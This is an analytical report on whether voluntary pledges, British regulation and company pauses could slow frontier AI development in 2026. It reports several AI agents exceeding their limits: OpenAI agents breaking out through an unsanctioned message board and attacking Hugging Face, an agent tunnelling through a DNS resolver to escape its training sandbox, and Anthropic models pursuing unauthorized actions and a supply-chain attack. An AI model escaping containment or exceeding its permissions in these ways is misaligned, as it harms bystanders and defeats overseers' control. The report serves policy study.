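Stuart Russell, a British computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote the standard textbook on AI and heads the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. He welcomed the Dumfries House Principles but told the BBC that companies could not keep acting as though they alone decide what happens, Thesis9 reported. He pointed to recent cyberattacks and to warnings that AI could soon undermine online encryption. People who have never used a chatbot rely on encryption whenever they pay by card, so a company that builds a system able to break it puts them at risk too.

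Russell also blamed governments. He said they had been courting AI firms with incentives while the firms warned about their own products. He thought it was time for governments to listen to those warnings, according to *Tech leaders agree to Dumfries House Principles for AI development* (2026), an article in The New Statesman, a Ghanaian newspaper that shares its name with the London magazine. Governments can trust the companies' warnings without trusting their decisions, just as an engineer can be the best person to say that a bridge might fall but have no right to decide how many people should drive over it.

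### What the parliamentary committees wanted

Byrne and his Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat colleagues on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had published a similar view a fortnight earlier, on 18 November, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). They praised the AI Security Institute but pointed out that, without legal powers, it cannot be sure of seeing a new model before release or hearing about an incident. Nor does anyone have to act when the institute thinks a model is less safe than its developer does. The MPs thought the government, which is accountable to Parliament, should decide which risks society accepts.

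They listed ten gaps in the British framework and recommended ways to fill them. One gap concerns what companies do before releasing a model, including how they train it, use it internally and contain it. According to Onwurah's House of Commons letter, OpenAI's agents were still being tested in July when they got past their limits by communicating through an unsanctioned message board. A law that applied only from release would have been too late to protect Hugging Face.

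On 14 September, MPs and peers on another committee, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, had asked for a new AI law. Its chair, Sobel, also introduced the bill to ban superintelligence, but the committee's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) is mainly about discrimination, privacy and the difficulty of getting a remedy. The members approved it on 9 September, three days before Amodei's essay, so they were not responding to the slowdown calls.

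The human rights committee wanted an oversight body with enforcement powers across the whole AI supply chain, from the company that trains a model to the council or employer that uses it (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). Its 20 recommendations include due diligence duties for developers and a ban on emotion inference, the use of AI to guess people's feelings (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*). Duties on developers would help when a recruiter's software unfairly rejects disabled applicants because of a fault in a model that another company trained. But a company could meet all these duties without slowing the training of its next model.

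### The protests

Geo News' *King Charles faces bold AI backlash* (2026) reports that campaigners wrote "AI? Eh naw" in giant letters in the sand at Prestwick, on the Ayrshire coast, in the days before the King's meeting. "Eh naw" is Scots for something like "er, no". The slogan rejects AI but doesn't specify what the campaigners wanted the King or the government to do about it.

Later protesters made more specific demands. The campaign group PauseAI drew about 1,000 people to a rally on 21 November and called for a formal moratorium on advanced AI systems, according to *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026). On 5 December, the day after the King's reception, hundreds of people marched through central London behind giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. The climate protest group Extinction Rebellion organised the march with Pull The Plug UK. The marchers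 wanted urgent regulation and a halt to the expansion of large data centres.

The British government could grant the marchers' second demand on its own by refusing planning permission. That would spare some British towns and rivers but would hardly slow frontier AI, since companies can train models abroad. PauseAI's demand would slow frontier AI a great deal, but Britain would need other countries' cooperation to meet it.

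### Testing, licensing, pausing and banning

People who agreed that AI needed binding limits could still want very different laws.

Mandatory testing is the mildest of the main proposals. A developer would have to give independent testers access to a model before releasing it, and could be fined for refusing. A bad result would not by itself stop the model from being used, so Byrne's committee also wanted the government to have the power to restrict or halt its use. Britain could enforce this against any company that sells its models in the country. Testing before release matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because a regulator can order the developer to take the files down but cannot recover the copies.

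Testers also have to know what to look for. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), describes continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. A poor test could make a dangerous model look safe.

Under compulsory testing, officials have to find a reason to stop a model. Licensing moves the burden of proof to the developer, which may not proceed until it has satisfied officials that the model is safe enough. Britain already licenses new medicines this way. Byrne's committee came close to asking for licensing when it called for both safety evidence before release and a power to stop a model.

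A licence for training would need a trigger that officials can check before the model exists, and the usual candidate is the amount of computation. European Union law, for example, presumes that a model poses systemic risks if its training took more than ten trillion trillion calculations. Computation is easy to estimate in advance but is a rough guide to danger, because developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same amount. Training without a licence would be an offence, and a company that broke the licence conditions could lose permission to operate.

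A conditional pause might begin only when a warning sign appears. Russell suggested a similar rule to the US Senate in 2023, under which systems would be taken off the market if they did certain unacceptable things, such as breaking into other computers. OpenAI's agents would have met that condition in July. PauseAI instead wants development to stop first and resume only when people know how to continue safely. In its January evidence to Parliament, PauseAI UK (2026) based its case on the documented risks of autonomous systems in high-stakes settings. Ed Davey's September call for a pause brought the idea into party politics.

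Inspectors could enforce a pause at data centres, because training a frontier model takes so many specialised chips and so much electricity that it is hard to hide. The government of every country with enough chips would need to let the inspectors in. Restarting would be harder than stopping, because somebody would have to decide when the danger had passed, and companies with billions of pounds at stake will press for an early decision.

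Sobel wants to ban superintelligent AI. Out-Law, the law firm Pinsent Masons' news service, reported that he told MPs it would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres" and that nobody knew how to keep it under human control. His Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill would apply in Britain, but he meant it as a step towards a global ban. The government would not support the bill, though Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reports that the government was open to narrower measures against national security risks.

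It is hard to define what the law should ban. The campaign group ControlAI has drafted a bill of this kind, though Sobel's may differ. ControlAI's *UK ASI Security Bill* lists four dangerous capabilities: attacking computer systems, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing high-risk technology such as chemical weapons. It defines the first as the ability to "independently gain unauthorised access" to systems or networks. OpenAI's agents arguably did that in July. A ban on systems with any one of these capabilities might therefore cover existing models, while a ban only on systems with all four could let developers go dangerously far before it applied. Developers often discover what a model can do only after they have trained it, so a safe ban would have to stop them well before their models reached the banned capabilities.

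### Whether companies would stop without a law

All these proposals rest on the premise that a company in a race will not hold back when doing so is expensive. If companies would reliably stop by themselves, a law would add little. When Byrne opened his inquiry, he said that "we cannot allow AI companies freedom to unleash dangers they cannot control", according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee.

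The best reply is that companies have strong reasons to be careful and know their models better than any official does. A company whose product hurts its customers loses them, and a regulator may take months to understand a fault that the company's engineers found in a day. This is a good reason to involve those engineers in writing the rules.

It works less well for the harms Russell had in mind. Hugging Face was a bystander in July, not a customer who had chosen to try OpenAI's agents, and so is nearly everyone who would suffer if a company lost control of a much more capable system. Companies that pollute also know their factories better than officials do, but few people think they should set their own limits on what goes into the river.

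### Huang's "responsible optimism"

Jensen Huang argued the opposite in front of the King at Dumfries House. He urged the guests to "lead with responsible optimism", build AI safely and open it to more people, according to The New Statesman. He also wanted them to be more ambitious and solve problems that matter to the world.

Three days earlier President Trump had called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Huang did not go that far, and he agreed that companies should hold back unsafe products. But he treated safety as something engineers achieve by testing and fixing each product as they build it. On this view, one company's unsafe product is no reason to slow the whole industry.

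Huang is also optimistic that a confident industry will spread powerful AI more widely. If only a few companies and rich countries have it, most people will benefit little. He has an obvious commercial interest in this, and Senator Jack Reed told a US Senate hearing on 3 December that Huang could not be trusted to tell the truth. But people who sell no chips can make the same argument, so it does not depend on Huang's honesty.

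### The cost of waiting

Byrne's committee wanted binding rules, but it also cited an estimate that supports the economic case for AI in Britain. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, estimated that AI could add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth. At the top of that range, Britain would produce an extra £38 billion a year, and its economy would be £400 billion larger after ten years. At the bottom, the gain after ten years would be about £120 billion.

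Even £120 billion would be a large gain, but slowing frontier development would not forfeit all of it, because much of it comes from ordinary businesses learning to use AI. An accountancy firm in Leeds can start using today's models whether or not Anthropic trains a stronger one this year. The committee thought people would adopt AI only if they trusted it, so it expected safety rules to help growth.

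The argument that AI will bring new medical treatments sooner is harder to answer. If a slowdown delays a treatment, people who die before it arrives will never benefit from it.

Cancer kills nearly 10 million people a year worldwide. If AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, a slowdown that delayed this by a year would lead to about a million more deaths. That would be terrible, but about eight billion people are alive today, so a slowdown that lowered the risk of human extinction by just 0.0125 percentage points would save as many lives on average. People who put that risk near 10% would expect an extra year of safety research to lower it by far more.

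Opponents of a slowdown can fairly reply that real patients would lose out for a reduction in risk that is only a guess. But some medical progress doesn't need frontier models. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is a specialised tool, and a limit on the most capable general-purpose models could exempt such tools. Researchers would lose more from a limit if the important discoveries came from general-purpose systems that can plan and run a whole research project.

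### Growth and regulation in the House of Lords

British politicians were objecting to tighter AI rules before anyone at Anthropic resigned. In a debate on 4 June, Lord Harper, a Conservative peer and former minister, spoke against a single AI regulator (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He wanted existing regulators to apply a set of principles, balanced against their duties on growth and innovation. Existing regulators already know the industries they oversee, such as banking or medicines, while a new body would have to learn about all of them at once.

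In a Lords debate on 8 January, published on Parallel Parliament, a speaker complained that companies had to prepare for "potentially heavy-handed measures" while the government left them "in a state of flux". The speaker thought this was no way to encourage growth in a booming industry. The complaint is reasonable, but a clear law would also end the uncertainty, perhaps sooner than another year of talks about guardrails.

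Neither speaker was answering a proposal to slow frontier AI. Harper's argument applies better to a hospital choosing diagnostic software, which a health regulator can assess, than to a swarm of agents that breaks into companies in several industries and countries. According to Parallel Parliament, another speaker in the June debate called the supposed choice between regulation and innovation "a falsehood that recurs with tedious inevitability". The speaker thought bad regulation was common but regulation of the right size was possible.

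### Whether a slowdown would favour China

If American companies slow down and Chinese companies do not, the Chinese companies will catch up and may take the lead. Beijing's response to Amodei was not encouraging. Stanisland Magazine's *AI Bill* (2026) reported that the foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, complained of fearmongering and said that confrontation and "vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI.

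If American models stopped improving, British companies might build more of their products on Chinese ones. Chinese developers increasingly release open-weight models, which Byrne's committee described as cheap, easy to adopt and hard to control after release. Greater reliance on these models would leave ministers with even less influence over the systems Britain depends on, although a slowdown is meant to increase human control.

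This is a strong objection to a slowdown by American companies alone, unless the slowdown is short. A country that is eight months ahead can spend three months on safety and still be five months ahead. The objection is weaker against a slowdown that includes China, which Amodei also wanted. President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that AI would "always remain under human control", according to the same magazine. His statement was not an offer to negotiate, but other governments can remind China that he made it publicly.

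The argument also assumes that the main danger is the wrong country getting powerful AI first. Coxon and Hubinger feared that no country would be able to control it. If they are right, the United States gains little by building powerful AI first, because it could not control the system either.

### Whether a slowdown would entrench the leading companies

Sceptics also suspected that the companies calling for a slowdown would benefit from it. Economists use the term "regulatory capture" when an industry influences the rules or the regulator to its own advantage. In 2024 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee called this a "real and growing" risk in AI, according to the Society for Computers and Law. The peers feared that a few technology firms might quickly consolidate their control of the market.

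Licensing paperwork can easily favour large companies over small ones. If a licence requires £5 million of safety evidence, Anthropic will barely notice the cost, but a start-up with 20 employees may have to close. The usual remedy is to apply the rule only to companies that spend very large sums on training. A start-up that builds a medical product on someone else's model would then need no licence.

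Whether a slowdown entrenches the leading companies depends on its design. If they have to wait while everyone else carries on, their rivals gain on them. But if governments ban any model more capable than today's best, the companies that already own those models stay ahead, because nobody can overtake them by building a better one. Palihapitiya's accusation that Amodei wanted to concentrate power in Anthropic is more plausible for such a ban than for a delay.

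The peers thought fears of human extinction were exaggerated and a distraction from more immediate problems, but they still called for mandatory safety tests of high-risk models, according to Decision Marketing's *Govt’s AI apocalypse fears ‘put UK tech goldrush at risk’*. They wrote before the July break-in and before AI systems were doing much to build their successors, so their view of the danger may be out of date, though their worry about market power holds up better.

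### Whether safety can keep up at full speed

The case against slowing down depends most on the premise that engineers can make each new system safe at the current pace of development. If they can, delay sacrifices lives and money for no benefit. But if that premise is wrong, the gains Huang promises may never arrive, because patients do not benefit from a medical breakthrough if people have lost control of the system that made it.

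Hassabis gave the best reply at the launch of the principles. He expects as much from AI as Huang does, but he said people needed "the time and space to get the science right" and that the window for doing so was getting shorter, according to the Associated Press story carried by ABC News. He also wanted about ten times as much money and talent to go into safety and security research. Huang could support that without slowing anything down. But new researchers take years to train, and if Hassabis is right about the window, many would finish training after it had closed.

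## Whether voluntary pledges and British influence can change the pace of AI

Hassabis wanted more time for safety research, but neither he, the King nor Burnham could make Google's rivals wait. Their effect on the pace of AI depends on whether companies keep promises that nobody enforces, and on how much influence Britain has over companies that mostly build their models elsewhere.

### What companies did with their earlier pledges

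The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 placed no duties on companies. Before the summit, the British government had asked more of them in a separate paper, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, which described nine practices. Under the first, a company would set risk thresholds in advance and be ready to pause development or deployment if the matching safeguards were not in place. Britain was suggesting conditional pauses almost three years before Amodei's essay.

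Several companies also committed at the summit to let governments evaluate their models, according to techUK (2024), the British technology industry's trade body. In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the leading companies had still not given Britain's testers access to models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic did so later in 2024, about a year late.

The next pledges were more detailed. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul that Britain and South Korea hosted together, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before a summit in Paris the following February. In its framework, each company would define the level of risk it considered intolerable. In the extreme case, it would not develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. These pledges were stronger than anything in the Dumfries House Principles, because they had signatories, a deadline and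 a situation in which a company would have to stop.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a review by the American AI evaluation group METR, found that four more companies had joined by December 2025, but only 12 companies had published policies. By that count, eight of the 20 had missed the deadline by ten months. The policies also varied a good deal. An earlier version of the review found thresholds for dangerous capabilities in nine of them, and found that Nvidia's emphasised risks in particular fields rather than focusing solely on catastrophe.

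The 12 policies scored poorly in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling and colleagues, 2025), which marked them against 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it decides who is responsible. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that copied the best practice from every other policy would have reached only 52%. Companies generally failed to say what level of capability would make them pause development, which was one of the most common gaps and the one that matters most for the pace of AI.

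Those marks were for what companies had written down. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead used companies' disclosed behaviour alone to score 16 of them on eight promises made to the American government in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was little more than 50%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model.

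A zero there may mean that a company protects its weights badly, or that it protects them well and sensibly says little about it. Outsiders cannot tell which, which is a serious weakness in a promise that depends on public pressure.

Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 showed British politicians how loosely a company can interpret a promise. Google did not publish details of the model's safety testing until weeks later. That August, Time magazine reported that 60 British parliamentarians had accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google said it was honouring them, but it also told Time that Britain's AI Security Institute had received the model only after its public release. Nobody had the power to decide who was right, and Google faced no penalty.

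### OpenAI's own rule and the Astra model

OpenAI promises in its *Preparedness Framework* that if a model still in development reaches a "Critical" level of capability, the company will have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risks during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI decided that its next model, Astra, might have reached that level for cyberattacks.

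OpenAI had already slowed down after the July break-in at Hugging Face. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August. The company also expanded its monitoring, which it estimated used about a fifth as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Axios suggested in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) that the slowdown might be the first public case of a frontier company slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

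This is the best evidence that a voluntary commitment can bind. OpenAI accepted delays to a valuable product weeks before the slowdown calls, so it was not simply joining in with Amodei. It is less clear how much the framework contributed to that decision. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI insisted its measures were more than a reaction to the break-in, but the company had plenty of other reasons to be careful after its agents attacked a third party.

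The commitment made OpenAI slow down and spend more on safety, but the company itself decided when it had done enough. Under the framework, an internal group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed the Critical rating and described stronger safeguards for release. OpenAI released Astra to the public that autumn.

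### The pause from 20 September to 1 October

Eight days after Altman agreed that companies needed to pace the development of frontier AI, another of OpenAI's agents reached outside its training environment. It was training on a search task and was supposed to use a stored copy of the web, with no connection to the live one. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) explains that the agent had access to a DNS resolver, the service that turns a web address into the numerical address computers use, and found that it could pass queries through the resolver to a public chatbot.

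OpenAI stopped that training run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The company said the pause would last until it had "validated that the gap is resolved" and tested the system further, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says the pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI also said it was making one lasting change, cutting off internet access when it trains frontier models, as Campbell (2026) reported on 23 October in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

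OpenAI's pause was real and expensive, but it differed from what Amodei had asked for. OpenAI took safety seriously by making its restart conditional on fixing a fault in its network, but it could then return to its previous pace. Amodei wanted the whole industry to improve its models more slowly, including companies that had not just had an accident.

Anthropic's pauses earlier in the year were similar to OpenAI's. After three incidents it disclosed in July, the company stopped outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, and it suspended some higher-risk training for several weeks. Most of its reinforcement learning had resumed by 1 September, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

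Repeated repairs can still slow AI development. If more capable models keep escaping, and companies stop each time until they understand why, the stops may become longer and more frequent. A company that learns to restart quickly will lose less time after each incident. But the July and September failures suggest that a first repair may not be enough, since OpenAI had announced its improved containment only a month before the agent found the gap.

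One OpenAI decision looks more like a general change of priorities. ABC News reported in September that the company was holding off on selling shares to the public that year while it continued its safety work. The delay may have been a sacrifice, though a company under investigation by many news organizations might have waited anyway.

### Releases and the rate of progress since September

The leading companies kept releasing models rapidly. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) titled its review *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI followed GPT-6 Astra with the stronger GPT-6.2 Astra.

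The companies released their models with some caution. Google initially offered another model, Gemini 4 Carbon, only to selected users. Anthropic's two models share the same underlying system, but the company restricts Mythos, which has weaker safeguards, to approved organisations in fields such as cybersecurity. Restrictions like these can reduce misuse without slowing development, because a company can use its best model to build the next one regardless of who else has access.

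METR measures AI progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. On 20 November, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that time horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would have grown by nearly 70% in the 83 days between Amodei's essay and the publication of the Dumfries House Principles. Losing 11 days, as OpenAI did, would leave a company's time horizon only about 7% shorter than it would otherwise have been.

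METR also had access to internal data at Anthropic, whose chief executive had started the argument. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the acceleration probably came from AI helping with the research, which Amodei had said worried him.

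None of this proves that the slowdown calls failed. A frontier model takes months to train and test, so companies had probably done most of the work on the autumn's releases before 12 September. Even if Anthropic had halved the pace of its research the next day, it could still have released Fable 5.2 in November. The releases do show that the companies did not hold back the models they already had. A slowdown in training would show up in the models of 2027, or sooner if companies published the start dates and computing power of their largest training runs.

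### Why the companies asked for shared limits

On 9 September, three days before Amodei's essay, Lehane (2026) wrote on OpenAI's behalf in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that AI-accelerated development "demands more than voluntary commitments". Lehane wanted mandatory national requirements in the United States for the few frontier laboratories, and shared standards for when development should slow or stop.

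OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published a fortnight after the essay, said developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue a frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments that nuclear operators make to show that a plant is safe. OpenAI admitted that nobody could yet make one as rigorous for AI. Its containment failure on 20 September illustrates the difficulty, because its safety case for that training assumed that the model could not reach the live internet.

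On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* that the laboratories agree limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. They presented this as the way to keep building AI without giving up human control. A laboratory would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

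The two men suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed the measure a week earlier and warned that AI-driven research might bring rapid breakthroughs as early as 2027. An advantage of perplexity is that any laboratory can calculate its own score. But later training can make a model much better at breaking into computers while doing little for its ability to predict text, so a limit on perplexity alone might miss that improvement.

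Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, found the usual gaps: OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories kept to it, or what would happen to one that did not. OpenAI had promised concrete proposals for pacing the frontier "soon" in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

OpenAI says it needs shared rules because its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". It has an interest in saying so, because a shared rule would also hold back its rivals. The claim is still believable, since customers can change supplier in an afternoon.

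The record since 2023 shows fairly clearly that voluntary commitments get companies to write policies, give some testers access and sometimes accept delays of a few weeks, especially after an embarrassing failure. There is no public case of a frontier company giving up its competitive position for months because of a promise. A single case of a company holding back a model it could have sold while a rival released a better one would be good reason to reconsider.

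### What the AI Security Institute can see

Britain's strongest asset is probably the AI Security Institute (AISI). Its researchers can test models in more depth than ordinary users can, as the results it published on 1 December show. They built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, had specialists review its security and left no deliberate way in. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes asking three OpenAI models to break in, with their cyber safeguards off.

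*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The network had no staff defending it, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute intended, so a well-run bank would be a harder target. Members of the public would also be using the model with its safeguards on. But criminals who steal a model, or train an equally good one, will run it without safeguards.

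This gave the British government independent evidence that OpenAI was right to rate its models Critical. Without the institute, ministers would have had to rely on OpenAI's own account of what the models could do. The evidence also allowed the government to warn the country, and the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately.

The results do not appear to have slowed anything. GPT-6.2 Astra was already on sale when the institute published them, and OpenAI did not withdraw it. The institute may have influenced the safeguards privately before the release, but outsiders cannot check this.

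AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, said that rapid progress had outpaced several of the practices companies use to manage risk, and that dangers were now appearing during development. The institute offered to work with companies on better practices, which might later become formal standards, but said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements".

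Companies have good reasons to cooperate. AISI points out that a state evaluator can use its national security expertise when it assesses a model, and no private tester knows as much about what hostile states are attempting. A favourable test also reassures customers. But a company could stop cooperating after an unfavourable result, which gives the institute a reason to soften its criticism when the public would most want to hear it.

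Access also exposes testers to the danger. In October AISI published an investigation into an incident of its own, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack. Supply-chain attackers tamper with software or services that their real target relies on. The institute probably learned more from studying the failure at first hand than it would have from any company's summary, but the incident also showed that even specialists in containing AI had trouble doing so.

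### A London headquarters, American chips and other people's laws

Britain is more likely to have influence over Google DeepMind than over other leading AI companies. Many of the company's researchers have homes and families in London, so moving them abroad would be harder than moving a training run. Hassabis can see ministers easily, and he was already sympathetic to a slowdown. Yet the company released those four models in seven weeks, which suggests that being based in London doesn't give Britain much influence over its pace. Hassabis answers to an American parent company that is competing with OpenAI and Anthropic.

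Britain has even less control over the hardware. Nvidia designs its chips in California, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of them, using machines from ASML in the Netherlands. The American, Taiwanese and Dutch governments could slow AI by restricting what those companies sell. Britain's best source of leverage is Arm, a Cambridge company whose designs Nvidia uses in the processors that work alongside its AI chips. But Arm's majority owner is Japanese, and if Britain tried to cut off Nvidia, it would start a serious dispute with the United States while barely affecting the chips already in data centres.

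Banning the sale of unsafe models in Britain would do more to protect British users than to slow AI development. Britain has about 3% of the world economy. A company might accept a British test to keep its customers there, but it would hardly delay its main research for them, since it could release the model everywhere else first.

The laws that frontier companies have to plan around come from outside Britain. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it met emerging legal requirements, and gave California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice as examples. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a violation, and the EU can fine one up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements its law will affect AI governance around the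 world.

Britain may still have had some influence on those laws. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, which is close to what companies had promised in Seoul sixteen months before the state's governor signed the law. The British paper of 2023 had described similar frameworks before that. Anthropic had written one before the Bletchley summit, so the idea was not purely British, and California might have legislated anyway. But a middle-sized country could plausibly have influence this way, by getting companies to make public commitments that a government with more power over them can then make compulsory.

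The route from voluntary pledges to law is slow. It took almost two years to get from the Bletchley summit to a signed law in California, and that law sets no general limit on how fast companies may improve their models. At the pace METR measured in November 2026, models' time horizons would double six or seven times in two years.

### Whether being neither American nor Chinese helps

Andrew Rogoyski of the Surrey Institute argues that Britain gets a hearing because it was a pioneer of AI but is not competing with the two leading powers. He also mentioned the appeal of Buckingham Palace and Britain's "independence of spirit", and said the country had historically played a large part in international discussions, according to the Associated Press story carried by ABC News.

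The Bletchley summit supports the argument, since few countries could have got both the United States and China to attend. The King's meetings support it less well, because the reports mention no Chinese company at either one. The meetings show that Britain can attract American executives, but many other countries also get meetings with them.

Britain has not always been neutral between the United States and China. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed the final declaration, while Britain and the United States refused. Burnham's technology deal with Washington also gives Chinese officials a reason to question his neutrality. He could reply that a broker needs good relations with the side most likely to object, and the United States had been the one resisting new international mechanisms.

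The evidence supports Rogoyski's limited claim that Britain is "a voice", but getting other governments to act is harder than getting them to listen. The United States and China can ignore a British proposal with few consequences, so Burnham has to persuade each of them that it would be safer under the agreement than outside it. He can offer the institute's evidence, a meeting place and a draft that neither power had to write.

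### What to watch in 2027

Several events would help to settle whether voluntary commitments or British influence were working. Those below are visible from outside the companies.

| Event | Stronger evidence | Weaker evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed release | A company holds back a finished model for months because of a safety result, with no incident to repair | A company stops for a fortnight to fix its network |
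| Slower training | Several companies publish the dates and sizes of their largest runs, and the gaps between runs grow | A chief executive says the company is being careful |
| Published audit | Outside evaluators criticise a company's plans in public and the company changes them | The company publishes its own summary of what the evaluators found |
| Rate of progress | The doubling time METR measures becomes clearly longer than 3.6 months over several new models | One new model disappoints |
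| British testing | A company waits for the institute's result before it releases a model | The institute publishes results for a model already on sale |
| G20 agreement | The United States and China accept a text with specific duties, a deadline and outside checks | Leaders endorse human control in general terms |

The earliest of these may be an audit, since American companies were supposed to have partnerships with outside evaluators by the end of December 2026. METR's November report on Anthropic shows what to look for in one. METR published an unwelcome estimate, which is a good sign, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers. Even if that reason is legitimate, readers can't check the conclusion without the evidence.

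The rate of progress will need the most careful interpretation. If the doubling time grew to six months, it could be because companies chose to slow down or because they ran short of chips or electricity. An apparent slowdown could also be a fault in the test, since METR warned that the newest models are getting harder to measure. Records of when companies began training runs, and why they postponed them, would help distinguish these explanations.

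Even a deliberate slowdown might have nothing to do with Britain, since American companies could be responding to Congress, a lawsuit or another escape by their own agents. The clearest sign of British influence would be a company withholding a finished model after a bad result from the institute, until the institute was satisfied.
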